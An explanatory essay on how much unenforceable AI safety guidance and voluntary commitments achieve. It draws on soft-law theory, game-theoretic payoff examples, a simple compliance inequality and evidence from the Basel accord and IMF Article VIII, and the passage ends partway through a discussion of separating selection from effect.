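# What non-binding AI safety guidance achieves when its issuer cannot enforce it

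## What is non-binding guidance, and who issues it for AI?

Non-binding guidance is written advice that the recipient can ignore without breaking the law. Health agencies issue it to doctors, professional bodies to their members, and international organisations to governments. It is a form of what lawyers call soft law, which covers written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Soft law also includes promises that companies or states sign without making them legally binding.

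Soft law is common in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2023 governments have founded institutes that advise on how to test these models. The companies have signed pledges and formed an association that publishes good practice, and courts have begun to circulate advice on how judges and their staff should use AI tools. In each case the issuer (the body that publishes the text) cannot make the addressee (the company, court or state the text is meant to guide) comply. Some addressees follow the text anyway, but it is hard to work out how many would have acted the same way without it.

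### Obligation, precision and delegation

The standard way to analyze soft law comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates norms on three properties, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. An injured party can seek a legal remedy only if the rule is binding, but it can protest, appeal to shared values or retaliate politically either way. Precision is how clearly the rule states what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. With the least precise rules, nobody can tell whether a given act complies. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

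A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant rates high on obligation, precision and delegation, because it is binding, sets a figure, and is applied by courts and an agency. Abbott and colleagues call law "hard" when at least obligation and delegation are high, and "soft" when the combination is weaker. The three properties vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the signatory governments. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security is moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

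None of the three properties measures how much a rule constrains people. To illustrate this for precision, the five scholars note that drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. They also deliberately left compliance out of their definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal force increases compliance. They wrote that it still needed to be investigated whether binding and non-binding agreements led to substantially different practice without strong delegation. Their main evidence that the difference mattered was the care with which states word their agreements, which is better evidence of what governments believe than of what works.

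They also did not think that harder law was always better, since a softer arrangement may suit parties whose interests diverge. Writers on AI policy are often less patient with soft law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that soft law was never meant to be permanent, and that treating it as permanent produces years of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability. The two positions conflict only if the parties intend to stop at soft law.

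### One AI document on the three scales

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments show how the scales work. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with sixteen companies signed up, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text, which is short, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

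The document imposes very little obligation. The companies describe their promises as "voluntary commitments", and the text does not provide for penalties, a court or a complaints procedure.

Some of the promises are more precise than others. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and anyone can check whether it did. The framework is a policy on how the company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The most serious promise, which the UK government highlighted in its press release, is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if precautions cannot keep the risk below a set threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. How precise this promise becomes therefore depends on the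 framework each company writes for itself.

Almost no authority is delegated to outsiders. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk falls below its threshold, and it promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in that judgement. The nearest thing to accountability is the company's promise to make any change to its approach public and give its reasons.

### Guidance, commitments, standards and binding rules

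People use these labels loosely. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appears under the heading "Guidance" on the UK government's website, although companies signed it. The distinction matters because signing raises a problem that advice does not, which is that the companies most willing to sign may be the ones that already do what the text recommends.

Guidance in the strict sense has no signatories. A good example is the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out principles agreed among the government bodies of ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Evaluators "should" state what a test is for before they run it, report methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members could not agree on how flexible a template for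 test reports ought to be, so the guidance leaves that open.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that the addressee makes in its own name. The newest large example is the accord that six AI firms, by the count in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, signed with President Trump at the White House at the end of September 2026. The phrase "morally binding", from the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), describes its status best. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the fullest account of the contents, saying that companies will run internal risk reviews, bring in outside auditors, and have their boards review the auditors' reports independently (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). This is slightly more delegation than at Seoul,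 because an outsider looks at the evidence. On Zuckerberg's account, though, the auditor only reports and the company's own board decides what to do, so no third party has authority to apply the rule.

Technical standards are precise specifications that anyone may adopt. Abbott and colleagues rate them low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation, and observe that parties often have reason to follow such rules if they expect others to. One example in AI is the C2PA specification, an industry format for attaching signed records of origin to images and video, including those a model has generated. The specification defines what makes a record valid.

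A binding rule applies whether or not those it covers agree to it. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't.

| Kind of norm | How it reaches the addressee | AI example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The addressee receives it | International principles for evaluating models | Low | Low | Low |
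| Voluntary commitment | The addressee signs it | Seoul commitments | Low | High on the deadline, low on thresholds | Low |
| Technical standard | The addressee chooses to adopt it | C2PA specification | Low | High | Low |
| Binding rule | It applies regardless | Californian statute of 2025 | High | Mixed | High |

### Three kinds of issuer

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, was the first of the government institutes. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is staffed by public employees, with no member companies. It tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes research and advice. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

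In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee explained that while cooperation is voluntary, a company may release a model the institute has never seen, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on as before when the institute rates a model as less safe than the company does. It said that British law lacks, among other things, a power to require access, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt deployment. The committee nonetheless called the institute's work invaluable and said that voluntary cooperation had made it possible.

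The American counterpart is an office within the Commerce Department. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) described the office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as a hub of expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use or build AI. The centre owed its existence to the executive branch. A bill to put it into law cleared a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).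 Such an issuer cannot compel the companies and has limited means of resisting its own government.

An industry forum, by contrast, belongs to the companies it advises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a non-profit association that publishes recommended practices on topics such as safety frameworks and helps its members exchange information. It has no public authority, and developers that have not joined have no obligations to it. Its influence over its own members is also legally limited, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. If the members jointly refused to do business with a developer they thought reckless, they could face an antitrust suit.

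The Judicial Conference of the United States is a judicial council that makes administrative policy for the federal courts. The Chief Justice presides, and the other 26 members are also federal judges. In 2025, the administrative office that the Conference supervises sent the federal courts interim guidance on AI tools. The Conference cannot tell a judge how to decide a case, overturn a decision, or dismiss a judge who disregards its advice. Overturning decisions is up to the higher courts, and only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

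### A ladder of powers short of enforcement

An issuer that cannot fine, prosecute or forbid may still be able to do a good deal. Its possible powers run, roughly, from the one that costs the addressee least to the one that costs it most:

1. **Advise.** The issuer publishes its view and leaves the rest to the reader.
2. **Collect data.** The issuer finds out what addressees do, through tests, surveys or regular returns, and may keep the results to itself.
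3. **Publish who follows.** The issuer names those who do as the guidance asks, and by implication those who do not.
4. **Demand a written reason.** The addressee may depart from the guidance but has to explain why.
5. **Expel.** The issuer shuts the addressee out of a group or withdraws a benefit it had been giving.

Most of these rungs have a parallel in the scale of delegated powers by Abbott and colleagues, which places recommendations with confidential monitoring below monitoring with publicity. They note that publicity is an implicit sanction on states that want others to see them as trustworthy, and that some international bodies can withhold technical help or the right to take part. Corporate governance offers a clearer model for the demand for reasons. British listing rules require companies to report whether they have followed a code of good practice, which is itself optional, and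 to explain any departure. A power on the fourth rung therefore often needs some binding law to support it.

The ranking is loose. Expulsion from a club that nobody values hurts less than a bad mark in a league table that customers read.

The three kinds of issuer are on different rungs, and some need permission to stay there. The UK institute can advise, and it can collect data for as long as companies let it. It has no members to expel, but it could stop offering its tests, which developers may value. The Frontier Model Forum learns what its members choose to share and, like any association, could in principle exclude one. The Judicial Conference is the most secure on the second rung, because its administrative office routinely gathers statistics from the federal courts, but it cannot reach the fifth.

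The UK government keeps a public list of the companies that have agreed to the Seoul commitments, and added names to it in February 2025. The list records uptake, the share of addressees who formally adopt a text. It is easy to mistake this for the compliance rate, the share whose conduct matches the text. To publish a compliance rate, someone would have to check what the companies do.

### Where the boundary runs

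Some binding rules go unenforced, just as guidance does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but Abbott and colleagues class wording of this kind as so general that one can hardly assess compliance. A precise rule can also go unenforced if nobody checks compliance, as with a speed limit on a road without police. People who break such rules face much the same practical consequences as people who ignore advice, namely none. These cases help isolate the effect of the legal label, because if people obey an unenforced law more often than equally unenforced advice, the label accounts for some of the difference.

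Some non-binding guidance is backed by a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration marks its guidance to drug makers as non-binding, but it also decides whether their drugs may go on sale. A company may follow the advice to avoid annoying the official who will read its application, so its compliance is poor evidence of what advice achieves alone. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI raises the same difficulty, because companies sign it by choice but have binding duties under the AI Act. Comparing these cases with guidance from issuers that have no enforcement power gives some idea of how much compliance enforcement can add.

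The hardest texts to classify are those that state no penalty but closely involve the state. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a government review of advanced models before release, using classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the scheme "voluntary in form". A developer that hopes to sell to the government may not feel especially free to decline.

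## Why would anyone follow guidance that nobody enforces?

Guidance can change what its recipients know and what they expect of each other, even if its issuer cannot punish anyone. Whether that is enough depends largely on the kind of problem the guidance is meant to solve. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do and only needs to find out what that is. In a cooperation problem, all the parties gain if all comply, but each gains more by being the only one that doesn't. The two game theory payoff tables below are invented examples with AI developers as the players. The numbers stand for whatever the developers care about, such as money, safety or standing.

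### Agreeing on a test format

Developers A and B both test their models for dangerous capabilities and want to compare results. Each can record results in format X or Y. The formats are equally good, but nobody can compare results across them. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
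| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, are choosing between X and Y. Each does best by matching the other, but neither knows what the other will pick. A government institute then recommends X. The payoffs stay the same, but each developer now has a reason to expect the other to use X, and each can see that the other has the same reason. X is now the better choice for both, and neither gains by departing from it. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

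*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives coordination as the simplest explanation of why states make non-binding agreements. When states mainly want to settle on the same choice, any way of naming that choice works as well as any other, so a treaty adds nothing. The International Olympic Committee, a private body that governments do not control, chooses the host city for the Games, and the countries that lost the bid do not stage rival Games. Twenty-seven states use a memorandum signed in Paris to harmonise how they inspect ships for pollution and safety, and none has much reason to depart from it.

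Parties may follow the guidance even if they prefer different options. If A has already built its software around Y, matching on X might be worth only 2 to A, but that is still more than the 0 it gets from not matching. The disagreement comes earlier, in the bargaining over what to recommend, and can stop an issuer from recommending anything.

### Delaying a release

Suppose A and B are each about to release a new model, and the safety work they ought to do first would take three months. If both delay, both release safer models and neither loses customers to the other. If only one delays, the other takes its customers.

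| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing. The same is true of B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both release and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both delayed.

If an institute recommends the three months of safety work and A is quite sure that B will follow the advice, releasing only becomes more attractive to A, since A would then get 4. The recommendation on formats worked by changing what A expected of B. Here A's best choice is the same whatever it expects B to do, so changing its expectations doesn't change its choice.

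The payoffs have to change, and repetition can change them. Suppose the two developers face this choice again with each new model, and each will delay only as long as the other has always delayed. If δ is the chance of another round after each one, delaying every time is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Releasing early is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Delaying is at least as good when δ is at least one third.

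Pairs of states do sustain cooperation like this. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration announced that it would not try to. Guzman and Meyer recount that both countries still kept to its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. They also explain why the method fails in larger groups. If one small country breaks a big environmental agreement, it is hard to believe that all the others will start polluting in response. A threat to retaliate is just as hard to believe among a dozen AI developers, some of them small. The method also works only if each developer can see whether the others did the safety work, and a rival's test programme is much harder to observe than its release date.

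The parties may not know whether they face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Guzman and Meyer suggest that states sometimes choose a binding treaty for what looks like a coordination problem because they cannot see each other's payoffs and want insurance in case they are wrong. Agreeing on a test format could easily become a prisoner's dilemma. If format X makes A's model look more dangerous than B's, A gains by reporting selectively in another format.

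The release problem could also be easier than it looks. Suppose releasing early carries a risk of an accident, which reduces the expected value of release by 2 for the developer responsible. Releasing is then worth 2 if the rival delays and −1 if the rival doesn't, and delaying is better either way. A developer that has underestimated this risk will release early by mistake. An institute can change that developer's behaviour by showing it the evidence, without any penalty or help from the developer's rivals.

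### Reasons to comply

The accident example illustrates the most ordinary reason for taking advice, which is that the advice is good. Following advice also saves effort. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article about treaties, argues that governments have few resources for analysis and keep them for urgent matters. Following an established rule takes less work than weighing its advantages and disadvantages every time. Officials also work by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has to win over colleagues who assume that the rule applies. Similarly, a developer with no specialists in biological weapons can use an institute's existing test, and once the test is part of the release checklist, someone would have to argue for removing it.

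Economists and rational-choice lawyers stress reputation most as a reason to comply. Guzman and Meyer argue that when a state breaks a promise, others trust its next one less, so it has to offer more to get the same deal. They add retaliation, where the injured party punishes the violator, and reciprocity, where it stops complying too. Retaliation also harms the party that carries it out, and in a large group each member would rather leave it to someone else.

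The reputational loss from breaking a commitment is limited in size and hard to predict, and outsiders often can't observe what happened. Without a neutral adjudicator, a party that feels cheated cannot prove it. It is also unclear whether a state has one reputation or a separate one for each subject, and whether that reputation belongs to the state or to its current government. Brewster, who has written on the limits of reputation as a reason to comply, notes how heavily Guzman's theory relies on it. The same uncertainty applies to a company that breaks a safety pledge. Customers who buy its models for writing software may not care, and a new chief executive may disown the promise.

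This mechanism also fits soft law that companies have agreed to better than soft law that only advises them. A company that signed the Seoul commitments can be caught breaking its word, while one that ignores an institute's advice can lose only the good opinion of people who think it should have listened.

If Guzman and Meyer are right, the penalty is weak partly by design. Court-awarded damages pass from one side to the other, but when a state loses its reputation, nobody gains. States that expect occasional violations may therefore prefer a soft agreement, accepting a few more breaches in exchange for a smaller loss each time. Guzman and Meyer accept that a soft agreement has less effect than a hard one with the same content, but a state may agree to stricter terms in return for not being bound.

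A company may also comply to prevent a binding rule or keep it mild. In the Nixon years, for example, American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese imports, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibited import quotas. The administration's lawyers therefore came up with a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers limited their own sales. Chayes and Chayes note that the producers might well have expected official action if they had not volunteered. AI companies that sign pledges while legislatures debate bills may be making the same calculation, whether or not voluntary action does prevent a law.

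Some people follow norms without calculating whether it benefits them. Chayes and Chayes quote Jon Elster, a leading theorist of rational choice, who came to think that social norms supply a motive "irreducible to rationality". They also cite a historian of the trade agreement, who found that its early meetings resembled a reunion of the officials who had drafted it. Breaking rules they had written would have embarrassed them personally. This is one argument for having a company's own engineers help write the guidance they will receive.

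Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, turned this into a theory. They distinguish coercion, which works through rewards and penalties, from persuasion, which convinces a state that a norm is right, and add acculturation, in which a state adopts its group's practices in order to fit in. They argue that legal scholars had focused on coercion and persuasion even though both face serious obstacles in human rights law. Acculturation requires neither penalties nor convincing arguments, so it could explain how unenforced guidance spreads.

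A state eager to fit in may copy the visible part of a norm and skip the rest. Goodman and Jinks address this objection themselves in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008), acknowledging that the evidence for acculturation includes persistent "decoupling", where formal commitments do not match practice. A developer could likewise publish a safety framework because every serious competitor has one, without changing how it tests models.

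Finally, a government or company may fail to follow guidance because it is unable to. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes time. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is harder, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, inspectors and money. In AI, a company can follow a request not to release a model simply by holding it back, but it may not know how to estimate the chance that the model would help someone build a weapon.

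If parties usually fail to comply because they lack the capacity, technical help will do more than criticism. But Chayes and Chayes offered this view as an assumption. They held that nobody could verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and that a "propensity to comply" was a more useful starting point for people trying to improve it. They also reasoned that long negotiations give each state time to build its own interests into a treaty. That fits a forum whose members write their own good practice better than an institute advising companies from outside. They also recognized that compliance does not guarantee success. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

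### A condition for complying

One inequality captures most of these reasons. A company follows the guidance if

*b* + *p* × *R* + *d* × *H* ≥ *c*

Here *b* is the private benefit of complying, including better information and a safer product, and *c* is the cost of complying. The chance that someone notices non-compliance is *p*, and the resulting reputational loss is *R*. The company's own compliance lowers the chance of a binding law by *d*, and such a law would cost the company *H*.

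Suppose complying with the guidance would cost a company 10 and bring it a private benefit of 4. If the company doesn't comply, there is a 0.3 chance that someone notices, which would cost it 10 in lost reputation. Complying also cuts the chance of a law that would cost the company 50 by two percentage points. The expected benefit of complying is 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so the company declines. If the chance of being noticed rises to 0.6, the benefit rises to 11 and the company complies. It breaks even when the chance is 0.5.

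Other changes can also tip the decision:

| Case | Private benefit | Expected reputational loss | Value of making a law less likely | Sum | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 10 | Declines |
| Chance of notice rises to 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 10 | Complies |
| Compliance cuts the chance of a law by 6 points | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | Complies, just |
| Technical help lowers the cost to 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | Complies |

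An issuer that can only advise has to raise the private benefit of following its guidance or lower the cost. An issuer that also collects data and publishes which companies follow the guidance can raise *p*, the chance that someone notices. But *p* is multiplied by *R*, so publicity achieves nothing if nobody who matters to the company minds whether it follows the guidance. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI developer, and the inequality is useful mainly for working out which of them a given issuer could change.

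The term for the threat of regulation does not show a second cooperation problem. Suppose six companies are all in the starting position, and each one that complies cuts the chance of the law by two points. If all six comply, the chance falls by 12 points, which is worth 6 to each of them. Each also gains the private benefit of 4 and avoids the reputational loss of 3, for a total of 13. After the cost of 10, each is 3 better off than if nobody had complied. But a company that declines while the other five comply is 5 better off, because it gets most of the protection and pays nothing. Each company would therefore like the industry to look responsible but prefer that the others do the work. An industry forum that could hold its members to a common standard would solve this, which may be part of the appeal of forming one.

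Elster, like Goodman and Jinks, describes people who comply because it is the norm, and the inequality leaves them out. Counting their discomfort at breaking a norm as part of *b* would only rename the motive.

### The Basel accord

Banking provides the best-known case of unenforced guidance spreading around the world. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the largest financial centres, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital to absorb losses, worth at least 8 per cent of their assets after weighting them for risk. Countries outside the committee had no say in the rule and no obligation to adopt it, but more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s. Quillin, who studied how the accord was negotiated, stresses that it had no enforcement mechanism and that there was no systematic political effort to spread it.

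*Compliance with International Soft Law* (Ho 2002) tries to explain why countries implemented the accord by examining which economic and political characteristics went with implementation across 107 countries. Nearly all of them had no part in negotiating the accord, since only about a dozen governments did.

Market forces explained part of the pattern, and Ho takes this as support for the reputational theory. The most consistent finding was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. That fits the view that governments used to legal constraint at home accept it more readily from abroad. Weaker evidence linked corruption and divided government to less implementation.

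The most surprising result is that countries that had recently been through a banking crisis were less likely to adopt the accord. If countries adopted it because they had learned that banks need more capital, these should have been the keenest. This counts against good advice as the main explanation, at least in its simplest form. But these countries may have learned the lesson and been unable to afford compliance, since their weakened banks had further to go to reach 8 per cent.

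Ho compares countries as they are, so some other trait that democracies share could explain part of their lead. Ho also measures implementation, which is closer to uptake than to what banks did. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards*, describes "compliance failure" with financial codes in East Asia and doubts that the international institutions had much interest in exposing it. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards*, uses South Korea and Taiwan to challenge the idea that market forces drove countries towards the accord.

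Countries also faced some pressure to adopt the accord. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) collects the reasons scholars have given for its spread, and several match the terms of the inequality. A ready-made rule saves a regulator the expense of designing one. Following international best practice protects the regulator from blame if a crisis comes. Adoption can help a country's banks enter the markets of committee members. But the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund also strongly encouraged countries to adopt the standards, and a government that hopes to borrow from them has to consider its access to loans as well as its reputation.

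Jurisdictions outside the committee adopted the later, more demanding versions of the accord only in part. Basel II, agreed in 2004, replaced a fairly simple ratio with ten components, some of which let banks use their own statistical models to measure risk. In a survey of 100 of these jurisdictions used by Jones and Zeitz, 71 reported implementing at least one component by 2015, but the average was about three and a half out of ten. Nineteen allowed banks to use their own models for any type of risk. For Basel III, the stricter version that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the average was 1.3 components out of eight. The survey was voluntary, and regulators that had adopted something were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

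Jones and Zeitz attribute much of this to complexity. The later standards call for highly skilled supervisors and for credit rating agencies, which many poorer countries lack. Chayes and Chayes also favoured explanations based on lack of capacity. Counting the countries that had adopted "Basel II" would not have revealed this problem. AI guidance could face the same problem, since its most demanding recommendations also need scarce specialists.

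Interests inside each country mattered too. Large international banks tend to gain from the new rules, while small or weakly capitalised ones tend to lose. MFW4A's *Basel standards and developing countries* describes how internationally oriented banks may press their own governments to adopt the standards for prestige and an advantage over smaller rivals, with little concern for safety. Interests can also differ within an AI company. Its safety team may welcome outside guidance that it can cite in arguments with the product team, even if the company's leaders would never have asked for it.

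### Whether self-interest leaves the guidance any work to do

On most of these accounts, companies and states follow guidance because it serves their interests. A sceptic can then say that the guidance does nothing, because they would have pursued those interests anyway. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made this argument about binding law in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that states act to maximise their interests, and that international law does not pull them towards compliance against those interests. If that holds for treaties, it should hold even more strongly for advice.

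Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, also models states as rational and selfish but rejects Goldsmith and Posner's pessimism. Guzman points out that they explicitly excluded any preference for complying with law at the outset, so their finding that states have no such preference only restates their assumption. A selfish state can still be constrained by a rule if breaking it has consequences that the same conduct would not have had without the rule.

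The company that faces a 0.6 chance of notice complies because the sum in the inequality is 11, which exceeds the cost of 10. If the guidance had never existed, there would be no recommended practice for the company to ignore, so nobody could notice it doing so, and it could earn no credit with legislators for complying. Only the private benefit of 4 would remain, and the company would not do the work. It acts from self-interest in both cases, but the guidance makes the work worth doing.

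The sceptic can fairly reply that reputation has become just another interest. Chayes and Chayes use a similar point against the sceptic. Once a state's good name counts as an interest, the claim that states comply only when it suits them loses much of its power, because any act of compliance will fit it. Testing the claim requires evidence of motive that is independent of the act. Guzman quotes the legal scholar David Golove, who criticised Goldsmith and Posner for inferring motives from events when there were "mountains" of direct evidence about what the decision-makers were thinking. Outsiders rarely have such evidence about AI companies.

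The objection is correct about some companies. A company that itself gains 12 from work that costs 10 would do the work with or without a recommendation. Suppose that of ten companies, three are like this, four comply only because of the guidance, and three ignore it. The compliance rate is 70 per cent. Without the guidance it would have been 30 per cent, so the guidance raised it by 40 percentage points. Someone who only counts the companies that comply cannot tell which of the seven did so because of the guidance.

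## How can we tell whether guidance changed anyone's behaviour?

To work out what guidance achieved, a researcher has to know what its intended audience did and what they would have done without it. Most research on AI guidance hasn't even established what they did, because it examines only what companies and governments have written down.

Suppose an institute recommends that developers test each new model, before release, for whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A researcher could study the result at four levels:

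| Level | What the researcher would count |
|---|---|
| Publication | Whether the institute issued the guidance, and what it asks for |
| Uptake | Developers that have adopted a policy promising such tests |
| Conduct | Releases that developers actually tested beforehand |
| Harm avoided | Attacks that the tests prevented |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A developer can adopt the policy without running the tests, or run them and learn nothing useful. Preventing harm matters most but is the hardest to measure, because serious attacks are rare and attacks that never happened leave no record.

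*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) analyses what 35 American states have published on AI in schools, including which sources the states cite and who wrote the documents, but this does not show what teachers then did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) moves from publication to adoption and scores the safety policies that AI companies have adopted. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 54 per cent. These are scores for documents, though, and a company with a thin document may test its models more carefully than one with a thorough document.

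Researchers measure whether companies adopt guidance, but not whether they act on it, mainly because they can see companies' published policies but not their conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Companies' own accounts of their compliance are a poor substitute because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the AI labs judge themselves by their own standards.

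### Compliance with and without the guidance

The earlier example of ten companies follows a general formula:

effect of guidance = compliance rate − compliance rate without the guidance

Suppose guidance has 100 addressees. Eighty comply, including 55 who would have done so anyway, so the guidance raised compliance by 25 percentage points. The issuer could truthfully report 80 per cent compliance, even though more than two thirds of those who complied did not need the guidance. Still, the guidance changed the behaviour of 25 of the 45 addressees who would otherwise not have complied, which is more than half.

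Anyone with access to the addressees can count the 80 that complied, but nobody can count the 55 that would have complied without the guidance, because the same addressees cannot both receive it and not receive it. Last year's compliance rate is not a reliable substitute for that second number. If compliance was already rising, the guidance will get credit for the trend. If it was falling, guidance that slowed the fall will look like a failure.

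Comparing signatories with non-signatories can also overstate a pledge's effect, because companies that already behave as asked tend to be the ones that sign. This is called selection. Suppose that the 100 addressees are companies that signed a pledge and that 80 of them comply, while 30 of another 100 companies that did not sign behave as the pledge asks. The gap is 50 percentage points, but the pledge caused only 25 of them. The other 25 are due to selection, since 55 of the signatories would have complied without the pledge, compared with 30 of the non-signatories.

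### When little was asked

High compliance may also mean that the text was easy to comply with. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were arguing against a group of scholars, including Chayes and Chayes, whose message they summarised as: states generally comply with treaties, and enforcement has had little to do with it.

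"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn where they once played Mahler. States also choose which terms to accept, and they seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that an agreement changed their behaviour.

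Downs and colleagues wanted to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating what states would have done from the situation when they signed, or from the trend before that, and admitted that both estimates are crude. They expected deeper treaties to need more enforcement. In their invented example, two countries have tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to stop either from cheating. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments. Even the threat of ending the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

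The real examples given by Downs and colleagues fit this reasoning fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before ratification. The treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe was deeper and had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that it was as deep as it seemed, because the Soviet system whose behaviour set the baseline no longer existed. That is a convenient explanation for an awkward case, and it leaves their claim about enforcement less secure than their claim about measurement. We still learn little from a compliance rate until someone estimates how much the text required people to change. This is especially true of an industry forum, whose members can recommend what they already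 do.

### Did Article VIII constrain states or screen them?

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement provides a good test of methods for separating selection from effect, because researchers have analysed much the same data in several ways and reached different answers. The article is binding, so their results are not evidence of what soft law achieves.

A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for it and rarely punishes a breach, but it publishes information on each state's policies that researchers can use to infer compliance.

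Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records for 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to compare states that had accepted Article VIII with states that had not. The comparison allowed for conditions such as economic growth, trade shocks and the time since a country last restricted payments. A state that had accepted had an estimated 69 per cent chance of restricting payments, against 87 per cent for an otherwise similar state that had not. The gap peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restrictions. Simmons attributed this to reputation, but conceded in a footnote that the analysis did not model why states chose to accept.

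Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, arranged the same data by how many years each state was from signing. Around four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The IMF usually waited until members had removed most of their restrictions before urging them to sign, so many signatories were already doing what the treaty required.

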